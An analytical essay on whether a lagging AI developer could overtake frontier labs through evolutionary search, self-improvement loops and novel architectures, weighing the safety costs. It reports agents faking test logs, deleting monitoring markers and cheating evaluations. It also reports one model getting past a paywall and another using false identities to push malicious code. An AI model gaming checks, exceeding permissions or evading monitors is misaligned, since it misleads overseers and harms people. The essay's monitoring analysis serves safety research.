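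Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* also counts faked test results as cheating. In one case, an agent faked a log of its code passing tests that it had never run, and later relied on that log. This is weaker evidence against evolutionary search, because the language model had that fault before the search began.

A successful cheat can also take over a population. Oved and colleagues found a program that scheduled only three of its 300 transactions, yet scored five times as high as the best independent solution. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick. Excluding the cheats cut evolution's advantage in that comparison from fivefold to 2%.

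Developers don't always notice when a search finds a way around its evaluation. Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, which searches for faster code for Nvidia chips, produced some impressive results that turned out to be bogus for this reason. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined the code and spotted the problem.

Systems that don't use evolution also cheat. In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to Lehman's collection, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 cases from across machine learning, including reinforcement learning and large language models. They argue that surprising behavior is common in systems that learn. If so, a developer that copied the leader would face it too. A self-modifying agent poses an additional danger because it can change the code that monitors it, as the agent that removed the markers did.

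### Whether tests, readable code and inherited training are enough

Testing every variant before keeping it only partly addresses these worries, because many trials give a flawed test many chances to fail. Suppose 1% of variants cheat in a way that the test misses, and a cheat always gets the top score. With 30 variants, there is a 26% chance that the winner is a cheat. With 150 it is 78%, and with 1,773 it is nearly certain. A second check that catches 95% of the cheats lowers the risk to about 7% with 150 variants and about 59% with 1,773. These numbers are made up, and they leave out the possibility that the population evolves to fool the second check as well.

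Tests also become less informative as the search moves away from what their designers anticipated. Sakana AI says it has seen three kinds of failure in two years of this work: searches that drift into unfamiliar territory, changes that pass benchmarks but fail in real use, and agents that find shortcuts around their constraints. It calls these the "central engineering problem" of self-improvement rather than rare exceptions.

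ASI-Arch shows how hard it can be to tell a breakthrough from a mistake. It discards any design whose loss falls more than 10% below the baseline, on the assumption that the model has seen the text it is supposed to predict. The rule is sensible because such leaks are common and large improvements are rare, but it might also discard the kind of architecture a far-behind developer needs, one with a tenfold compute-equivalent gain. Under a scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, ten times as much compute lowers a language model's loss by about 11%. Loosening the rule to keep such architectures would let in more leaks.

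Current searches may not produce designs unfamiliar enough to be a serious danger. ShinkaEvolve often stayed close to the solution it started from, and ASI-Arch's best designs relied on well-known components. In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, AI agents repeated an experiment once done with people, evolving images with no target. The agents kept returning to similar images and made smaller conceptual leaps than people had, although giving them diverse personalities helped. These limits are reassuring for safety, but they also make the searches less likely to discover a new paradigm.

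A second reply is that people can read the code. Zhang and colleagues caught the missing markers this way, since their archive records every change. But reading every program in a search with thousands of variants would take a lot of time. Reading the code for a new architecture also doesn't explain what a network with that architecture has learned, or why the design works better. The same is true of many architectures designed by people, but their designers usually had some reason to expect them to work, which gives others a place to start.

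The third reply is that an evolved agent inherits the safety training of the language model inside it. This helps, but the agent can lose some of the benefit even if the model never changes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of earlier tasks, and introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools. This happened even with leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

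If the search starts training new models from scratch, they inherit none of this safety training, and the developer has to add its own. So the reply works best for searches that only change the code around an existing model, but those are also the least likely to let a developer overtake the leader.

### Making open-ended search safer

Ecoffet and colleagues describe the basic problem as a tension between control and creativity. If researchers could predict everything a search would produce, they wouldn't need the search. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) treats open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration, and suggests borrowing methods from reinforcement learning that keep exploration safe or penalize large side effects. It says these systems are likely to be more dangerous when they act in the real world than in narrow simulations.

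*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) recommends continuous safety tests, oversight by people and machines, and guidelines that change with the system. Fixed guidelines could become outdated as the search produces new results, but adaptive guidelines could themselves drift. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-modifying system a part that it can't edit and that can stop the rest. These are mostly proposals, and nobody has shown that they work for a search powerful enough to produce a frontier system.

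Researchers have more practical experience with preventing cheating:

- *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) recommends letting the language model edit only selected parts of a program. When it could rewrite whole files, it cheated more often and in subtler ways.
- *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has a second agent read each successful program and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents.
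- *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search that exploited a missing check on the length of its output. The researchers added the check and ran the test again.
- Google's researchers ran small searches first and compared the score they were optimizing with results on separate data before starting a larger search.

A far-behind developer would have the resources for most of these measures, but each takes staff time or compute that could go toward more trials. Restricting edits also makes it harder to find a radically different method. A developer trying to overtake the leader might be tempted to skip these measures, but it would then risk spending its small budget on improvements that aren't real.

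According to heise's *AIs that program themselves*, Sakana has promised to publish its results, including negative ones, and to build verifiable safety mechanisms into its self-improvement loops. Publishing lets outsiders find mistakes, as one did with Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer. A secret project under a ban on advanced AI would have to find all its mistakes itself.

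## Self-improvement loops and agents that run without supervision

A self-improvement loop can cover much more of the research than an evolutionary search does, from proposing ideas to training the next model. How much of its research a developer automates is a separate choice from whether it lets agents run unsupervised, though people often imagine the two together. A developer can have AI do most of its research while people approve every step, or let agents work unsupervised for days on jobs unrelated to building AI.

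### Why a small developer might want both

Automated research appeals to short-staffed developers, which may be unable to match the leaders' salaries but can still pay for AI that does part of a researcher's job. Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which the company described in *Nature* in March 2026, comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Writing a paper falls far short of building a better model, but it involves many of the same tasks.

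Unsupervised agents appeal to a developer that is short of time. According to Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude writes much of the code while the engineer directs and reviews. Anthropic warns that this figure overstates the productivity gain. Still, when AI writes code this quickly, checking it takes up more of the working day.

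Suppose a task takes ten hours, nine to write the code and one for a person to check it. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour, the task takes an hour and a half, and checking takes up two thirds of that. Skipping the check would triple the speed, so a small company that can't afford to hire more reviewers, as a rich one can, may be tempted to stop reviewing.

An unsupervised agent can cause damage while it works. If it does AI research, it can also introduce a flaw into the next model, which may then do AI research itself.

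### When a loop speeds itself up

In the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms make a model more capable for the same training compute. A more capable model gets more research done, and that research produces better algorithms. But ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. The loop accelerates by itself, with no extra people or chips, if

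r × c × e > 1.

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The model measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The number c is how fast those points rise as efficiency grows, and e is the proportional increase in research effort that each extra point brings.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They put c at about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. To keep progress from slowing, each 0.065-point gain must raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per full point.

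They roughly estimate that a point has recently brought less than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Even a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, would come to only 9% per point. A 1% gain in efficiency would then add about 0.6% to research effort, and the developer would have to supply the rest by hiring people and buying chips, both of which are hard for a far-behind developer.

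Automating all of AI research wouldn't guarantee acceleration. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an "intelligence explosion". In the growth model, such an explosion happens only if better machines speed up research faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

The loop might also produce only a short burst of progress. AI helps most with work that a computer can check automatically, such as making code run faster. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, tuning can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve quickly at tasks like these but more slowly at work that is hard to grade. A developer could then pull ahead on coding benchmarks without overtaking the leader in general capability.

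### What a tenth of the compute does to the loop

Research takes both thinking and testing, and AI supplies mainly the thinking. A formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough sense of how the two combine. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains, it makes software progress proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

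where labor includes the work of both people and AI.

Suppose a leader and a small developer have research teams of equal size and quality, but the small developer has a tenth of the compute. In the table, the leader's pace without AI is 1.

| Who uses AI researchers | Leader's pace | Small developer's pace | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.35 | 2.8 times |
| Only the small developer, whose research labor rises tenfold | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.8 times |
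| Both, with the same tenfold rise | 3.55 | 1.26 | 2.8 times |
| Both, but the small developer can run only a tenth as many AI researchers | 3.55 | 0.51 | 7.0 times |

If the leader ignored self-improvement, a small developer with a tenth of its compute could do research faster. If both use AI equally well, the gap in their research pace returns to what it was. The last row is probably the most realistic, because AIs that do research need chips to run. In that row, the leader adds the equivalent of nine human teams and the small developer adds 0.9 of one, so the self-improvement loop makes the leader's advantage much larger.

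To match the leader's pace with a tenth of the leader's compute for experiments, the small developer would need about 6.6 times the leader's research labor. It might make up part of the difference with cleverer agents or better human judgment about which experiments to run. It could also copy some of the leader's discoveries, a possibility the table leaves out.

By the same formula, an increase in labor raises total research effort by only about half as much. A loop could keep accelerating on fixed compute only if each capability point made research labor nearly 30% more productive, rather than 15%.

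Training compute can also limit how far a self-improvement loop goes. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, so capability never rises above T². A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have a limit a hundredth as high. Nobody thinks real AI follows this formula exactly, but any improvement that depends on scale tends to put developers with less compute at a disadvantage.

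The leader also benefits from a financial loop. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which help build better models. A far-behind developer can do this too, but from a much lower starting point.

### How fast the leaders' loops already run

The best evidence about a real self-improvement loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, sent staff to Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

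METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the numbers:

- On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
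- Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.
- METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and called this very uncertain.

AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

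Doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is at METR but didn't work on the assessment. Capability also depends on training compute, which wasn't growing any faster, so algorithms had to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labor and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labor had to become about four to nine times as productive. Sustaining that pace requires an even larger gain, which she guesses is about tenfold, because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain from their internal models.

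None of this proves that the loop has become self-sustaining, because AI can double the pace of research while the developer still depends on new chips to maintain that pace. But the estimate of 9% per point used an older survey, and the true figure may have risen since. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

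How much a far-behind developer could gain from the same tools depends on what caused the speedup. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Tadepalli argues that much of it came from growth in research compute, which includes the compute for testing ideas. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling both research labor and research compute makes a lab progress twice as fast, while doubling labor alone makes it progress about 1.5 times as fast. So a developer that bought the same AI tools without the extra chips would gain much less from them.

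Outsiders can't check METR's main conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are a reason to trust the numbers less, but Anthropic's explanation suggests that it thinks rivals could use what it has learned about running the loop.

OpenAI also runs a self-improvement loop. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元*, a 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists Alibaba, Xiaomi and ByteDance among the large Chinese companies working on self-improvement. The method helped the small developer in the table under the condition that the leaders had overlooked it, and that condition no longer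 holds.

### Using the leader's model to build the next one

Parker Whitfill of METR, who helped write the growth model, has questioned whether self-improvement protects a leader's position. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, a follower could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop the earlier models. Each release would give the leader's rivals an automated research team as good as the leader's own.

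Leaders can respond by keeping their best models private, releasing weaker or narrower ones, or limiting outsiders' use of them. They already keep some models private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a leader that released nothing would lose revenue, and someone could still steal its models.

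The follower's bigger problem is the cost of running the model. Whether it rents GPT-8 or runs a stolen copy on its own chips, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget can run only about a tenth as many AI researchers. It would still be in the last row of the table, with too few chips for its experiments. The leader will usually have had the same model for months before releasing it, and can also use it to build GPT-9.

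Whitfill's argument is therefore good evidence that a leader can't rely on self-improvement to keep rivals far behind. It supports overtaking only if the leader stops, or if the follower adds something that the leader's own copy of the model wouldn't find. A pause that applied only to officially approved developers could cause the leader to stop.

### Can the loop work on modest compute?

Sakana AI's plan for self-improvement on a national budget depends on learning more from each trial. In Greenblatt's formula, that would have the same effect as more research compute. If Sakana learned ten times as much from each trial as the leader did, it would make up for running fewer experiments.

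A METR experiment from July 2026 gives this some support. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Improvements by people cost roughly $2,500 in labor for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run.

A small company can easily spend a few thousand dollars. If agents run out of good ideas by that point, a leader that spends a hundred times as much on the same search gains little advantage over the small company. But a loop that stalls so soon won't get anyone past the frontier either. The result comes from one task, and the agents' curve comes from a single run, so newer agents may keep improving for longer.

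Recursive has more to show. In October 2026 it released Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, reports that a small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months. Recursive says its automated research system, the Eureka Machine, helped with nearly every part:

- It worked on the training data, the training recipes and the infrastructure.
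- It searched for the model's overall design, which has 40 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion for each token.
- It compressed the output layer to 4 bits per number, which Recursive says goes "against common practice". The company's chief executive said that low-precision work of this kind shrank Flint by 71% with almost no loss of quality.
- It wrote code that, according to Nvidia, made Flint 55% faster on some of Nvidia's machines.

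This is impressive for a small team, but Flint uses a familiar mixture-of-experts design. Most of the specific gains make a model smaller or faster, which a computer can easily measure, but don't make it more capable than the leaders' models. Recursive also has an obvious reason to give its system as much credit as it can.

To complete the loop, the Eureka Machine would have to build something that improves the Eureka Machine. Flint, a coding model that runs on a laptop, isn't the most likely candidate. A week before Flint's release, Huxiu wrote that no company had yet completed such a loop and that Recursive had no results that outsiders could verify. Outsiders can now test Flint using its published weights, but they can't tell from the weights how much of the model the AI built.

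### How errors pass from one generation to the next

A developer that uses AI to automate its experiments may also have AI write the next model's training data, grade its answers and design the tests used to decide whether it is ready. If the AI has a fault, each of these jobs can pass it on to the next model.

Suppose a model is slightly biased toward work that looks finished over work that is correct. It grades its successor's answers, so the successor learns to make its work look finished. The successor then designs the tests for the next model, and those tests reward the same habit. Each model passes its tests, so the scores don't reveal the fault. A person who checked some of the work by hand might notice it, but a reviewer model from the same family is more likely to miss it because it may have the same bias.

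The risk that a serious flaw gets through a self-improvement loop depends on how many flaws reviewers catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new generation has a 10% chance of picking up a serious flaw, that any flaw missed in review stays in later generations, and that reviewers get neither better nor worse. If they catch 90% of flaws, the chance that at least one gets through in ten generations is about 10%. If they catch only half, it is about 40%. A faster loop reaches the tenth generation sooner, which leaves people less time to notice a problem.

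Better models could also be better reviewers. An AI system might find faults in training data that no person would have time to read, and people pass on mistakes too. This is a good argument for using AI to check AI research, but a weaker one for removing people, since someone has to check whether the AI reviewers have improved.

Developers that copy the leader train on its outputs, so they can inherit its faults. But they usually do this once per model, and they can compare the result with the original. A developer whose self-improvement loop has run for several generations without an outside model has no similar original to compare with.

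### What agents have done at well-staffed labs

In 2026, agents from the leading companies did things that nobody had asked them to do. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude got past a paywall during an internal statistics project at Anthropic and collected vote counts from the state of Georgia. According to Anthropic, Claude accessed only totals, not individual records or any voter registration system. The damage was small, but Claude had no permission to take the data, and this happened at a company that studies this kind of behavior.

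During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities and used them to pressure a real person outside the test, who maintained a software project on GitHub, to accept malicious code. The institute says its investigations haven't found evidence of real-world harm.

METR and the research organization Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the system in use, but METR hasn't verified this. METR has also investigated how agents reasoned and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

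These cases are better evidence of weak control than of great damage. None of the known harm came from an agent that was training a new model, so they don't show that agents have corrupted a successor. But companies with large safety teams and plenty of money still failed to keep their agents within bounds, so developers with fewer people watching shouldn't assume they will do better.

### Whether a far-behind developer would do worse

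A far-behind developer would probably be less careful per hour of agent work than a leading one. Monitoring takes staff, and an AI monitor uses compute that could go to research. Outside testing also takes time, and METR did this kind of work at Anthropic and OpenAI, not at a startup. Without such testing, a small developer might never learn that its monitoring had failed.

For now, most of the danger from unsupervised agents probably comes from the leaders, because they run so many. If a leader runs ten times as many agents as a small developer, the small developer's agents would need ten times the incident rate to cause as many incidents. The leader's agents are also more capable, so a single incident can do more damage.

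A small developer that rents the leader's model may get some of the leader's protection, since the leader can monitor how customers use it. That protection ends when the developer switches to open-weight models or ones it has trained itself, which it must eventually do to overtake the leader. It would then have increasingly capable agents, few people to supervise them and no outside company monitoring their use.

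### Safeguards for automated research

Several proposals start with measurement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* recommends publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish their rate of algorithmic progress, their spending on people, experiments and AI labor, and the share of technical advances that AI produced.

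Companies don't always welcome such checks. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic splits its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

Another approach is to set a threshold for acceleration that triggers stronger precautions. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met when capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. An earlier warning level also seems to have been hard to judge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said they might already have crossed that level.

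A threshold like this would work poorly for a far-behind developer. The developer might double its pace just by copying a new method from the leader, which has little to do with automated research. Or it might leave all its research to unsupervised agents and still progress too slowly to reach the threshold. Rules about who reviews an agent's work would apply to such a developer more directly than rules about speed.

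Tadepalli's analysis supports regulations that restrict research compute. Such limits could slow the leaders' self-improvement loops, but far-behind developers already use so little compute that the limits might not affect them.

The least demanding safeguard for a small developer may be to have a person approve each new model before it helps build the next one, using tests that the loop can't access or change. This takes much less time than reading all the code, and it lets a person check for faults before they pass to the next model. It would miss faults that the tests don't cover, and it wouldn't stop an agent from misbehaving between approvals. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could still run the tests if it was willing to wait for the results.

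## Architectures that current interpretability tools were not built for

A self-improvement loop or an evolutionary search could produce an architecture that nobody has studied. A developer can also choose one deliberately, since several alternatives to the ordinary transformer may use less compute. In the worst case, the developer would have a capable model and no working way to check what it was doing. How likely that is depends on which safety checks fail on the new architecture, and the loss matters more if those checks were useful to begin with.

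### What safety researchers rely on

People oversee an AI system by auditing it before release, monitoring it in use and investigating when something goes wrong, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Most of this work relies on behavioral tests, visible reasoning and interpretability tools.

In a behavioral test, researchers give a model a task, sometimes one that tempts it to misbehave, and watch what it does. This requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same tests work on any language model, whatever its architecture, and have the same limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability research, warns that safety measures based on behavior can miss a model that only appears to share its developers' goals. Systems that don't use language, such as a Sudoku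 solver, need new tests because researchers can't question them in words.

A monitor, often another AI model, can read a system's visible reasoning while it works. This can catch far more misbehavior than watching actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) calls this advantage fragile because it may depend on how developers train models today. The advantage carries over to a new architecture only if the new model also does its difficult thinking in words.

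Interpretability tools work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a small second network that rewrites a list of activations, x, as a longer list, h, in which nearly every entry is zero:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), and x̂ = W₂h + b₂.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from h. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many entries of h at once. Each entry of h is a feature. Researchers try to work out what a feature represents, such as a programming language or an angry tone, by looking at the text that activates it. They can also add the feature's direction to the activations and see whether the output changes, which is called steering.

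None of this arithmetic requires a transformer, but researchers have to know which numbers to read and when, and that differs between architectures.

### State-space and other recurrent models

A transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this part of the work. A recurrent model instead keeps a running summary of the text, its state, and updates it with each token. In simplified form,

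hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,

where xₜ represents the new token and hₜ is now the state after reading it. Aₜ controls how much of the old state the model keeps, and Bₜ how much of the new token it adds. In Mamba, probably the best-known state-space model, both depend on the token, so the model can hold on to a name and drop a filler word. RWKV, another recurrent design, uses a simplified kind of attention to similar effect. The state stays the same size however long the text gets, which makes long texts much cheaper to process.

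Mamba has no attention weights for researchers to examine. In a transformer, these weights indicate how much the model draws on each earlier token. Partly for this reason, the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives Mamba a 10 for efficiency but only a 5 for interpretability. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because researchers have argued for years about whether attention weights explain what a transformer does.

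Other tools seem to transfer fairly well. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three of them on recurrent models:

- For steering, they averaged a model's activations over answers that showed some behavior, subtracted the average over answers that didn't, and added the difference back while the model ran. This changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.2 in a similar transformer. It had little effect on flattery or refusals in either.
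- The tuned lens turns each layer's activations into a guess at the next token. The guesses improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers.
- They trained Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple classifiers (probes) could still find the right answer in its activations, even though they had been trained only on easier questions without Bob.

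The last result matters most for safety, because it suggests that a recurrent model's activations can contain correct information even when its output is wrong. But the probes were far from perfect. On the harder questions, they ranked a true case above a false one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Paulo and colleagues also steered a recurrent model by changing its state, a method that isn't available for transformers. Combining this with ordinary steering helped only slightly. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have since adapted several more methods to Mamba and RWKV, with varying success. They also report that nobody has properly explained how these models store information in their states.

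The largest recurrent model in the 2024 experiments had 7 billion parameters. Developers have built much larger hybrids that mix recurrent layers with attention, such as AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large (2024), which has 398 billion parameters.

### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model writes from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and guesses all the missing tokens at once. It keeps some of its guesses, blanks out the rest and tries again, until no blanks are left. Developers train it by hiding a random share of each text and having it fill in the gaps. Because it can keep many tokens in one step, it may need fewer steps than an ordinary model.

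Many diffusion language models are built on transformers, but interpretability tools still need adjusting to work on them. Interpretability researchers often study how a model chooses its next token, for example whether it begins its reply to a harmful request with "yes" or "no". A diffusion model fills in several positions at once, so it has no single next token to study.

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built the first sparse autoencoders for diffusion language models. They had to choose whether to collect activations from the masked positions or from the tokens already filled in, and they had to reapply steering at every denoising step. They compared Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B with ordinary language models of about the same size.

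The adapted tool often worked better than the original. The steering score rises when the text expresses a chosen concept more strongly and falls when the text becomes less fluent. In the deepest layer tested, the best score was 0.38 for Dream-7B, a diffusion model, and −0.02 for Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary model. In one of the middle layers, Qwen scored slightly higher, with 0.14 against 0.11. Dream's advantage is probably because researchers can steer it at each of its 30 diffusion steps.

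These results are good evidence that an unfamiliar way of generating text needn't make a model harder to interpret or control. They are weaker evidence about safety, since making a model write more about a concept is much easier than detecting when it lies. The results also may not carry over to larger models. Ant Group's LLaDA2.0 had reached 100 billion parameters by late 2025, more than ten times as many as the models in the study.

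Visible reasoning might also become less useful for monitoring. A diffusion model could, in principle, fill in its answer before it has finished the reasoning meant to produce it. A monitor couldn't detect this from the final text alone, but it could if it saw every denoising step.

### Models that reason without words

Latent-reasoning models refine their internal numbers several times before answering instead of writing out their work, so monitors have no written steps to read. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) lists faster answers, more compact reasoning and sometimes better accuracy among the advantages. All of these appeal to a developer short of compute, since every written token takes compute to produce.

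Ordinary transformers do some latent reasoning too. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) finds that most of it happens as information passes from layer to layer. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it has to generate more tokens to reason for longer. A latent-reasoning model can run the same layers again instead.

Looped transformers gain effective depth without extra parameters by running through the same layers repeatedly. A model with L layers that runs through them T times has an effective depth of L × T. Ouro-2.6B, a looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, which gives it an effective depth of 192.

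Looped models can still write out their reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) found no evidence that looped models are systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. However, extra loops made the written reasoning less revealing on some tasks. Few open looped models reason well, and those that do are small, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

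A frontier developer may already be using looping. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If the report is right, a developer with enormous compute has made looping work at the largest scale, and a far-behind developer would not surprise leading developers by using it.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is much smaller, with about 27 million parameters, and it solves puzzles rather than writing text. It has two connected modules, one updating quickly and the other slowly, and runs them for many rounds before answering. A later relative, the Tiny Recursive Model, uses a single network.

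Even a small model can be hard to understand. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) concluded that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model is closer to a structured guesser than a reasoner. In theory, the model should settle once it has found a solution, but they found cases where it didn't. Their analysis led them to choose the answer by a vote among several attempts, which improved the model's accuracy at Sudoku. They also note an earlier experiment in which the hierarchy the model is named after contributed little to its performance.

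*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) objects that Ren and Liu never tested whether the patterns they found affect the model's answers, and sets out to test this. So researchers have been able to study this architecture with familiar methods, such as changing activations and observing the effect. But they needed more than one attempt to work out what a tiny puzzle solver was doing, and a language model thousands of times larger that reasoned the same way would be much harder to study.

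### Brain-inspired and spiking networks

In a spiking network, a unit sends a pulse only when its input builds up past a threshold, so on suitable hardware the network uses little energy while most units aren't sending pulses.

The Chinese SpikingBrain models combine this idea with more familiar ones. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes their use of spike coding, mixture-of-experts layers and linear attention, which keeps a compressed, constantly updated memory like a recurrent model's state. The developers converted the first version's two models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, from existing language models rather than training them from scratch. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) reports that the smaller one starts answering more than 100 times sooner when the input is 4 million tokens long. In theory, it could also use less than a fortieth of the energy for its calculations. The team designed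 its training system for chips from MetaX, a Chinese company, which would help a developer that can't buy Nvidia's.

There seems to be no published interpretability study of SpikingBrain. Sparse autoencoders might transfer well because spiking activity is already sparse, and a converted model may keep some of the original's features, but both ideas are untested guesses.

Pathway, an AI company, has a brain-inspired model called BDH-CQ that also reasons without words and has only 150 million parameters. It does well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026) in *What Comes After Transformers?* that putting reasoning into words "is not the optimal way to do reasoning". Reasoning without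 words may be more efficient, but it removes the written steps that monitors read.

Some brain-inspired designs aim to be easier to interpret than transformers. In *BriLLM*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a language model in which every token is a node in a network, and a signal travels between nodes to choose the next token. They say this makes the whole model interpretable, rather than just its inputs and outputs. Labelling every node doesn't explain why the signal took one path rather than another, but it is more than a transformer offers. However, BriLLM has a vocabulary of only 4,000 tokens, handles sequences of 32 tokens, and performs about as well as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

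### Whether less studied means more dangerous

Researchers do not understand any frontier transformer, although people who worry about unfamiliar architectures sometimes make comparisons that assume they do. Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods leave many behaviors unexplained and are hard to apply to the largest models. They add that the field mostly assumes, without having tested it, that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

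Sparse autoencoders build a simplified copy of part of a model, but the copy can produce the same output in a different way, so the original could still be deceptive even if researchers find no sign of deception in the copy.

The standard architecture has also moved away from what the tools were designed for. Many current models use mixture-of-experts layers, with eight to 256 or more experts. Researchers often study what an activation does by changing it and observing the result. In these models, the change can also send later tokens to different experts, which makes it hard to separate the activation's direct effect from the effect of the rerouting.

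So losing interpretability tools may do little harm today, while losing visible reasoning could do a lot. The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Suppose behavioral tests catch 50% of serious flaws, reading visible reasoning catches 80% and interpretability tools catch 20%, and that the checks are independent.

| Model | Flaws that get past every check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 8% |
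| New architecture with visible reasoning but no interpretability tools | 10% |
| Latent reasoning, interpretability tools work | 40% |
| Latent reasoning, no interpretability tools | 50% |
| Ordinary transformer whose visible reasoning catches only 40% | 24% |

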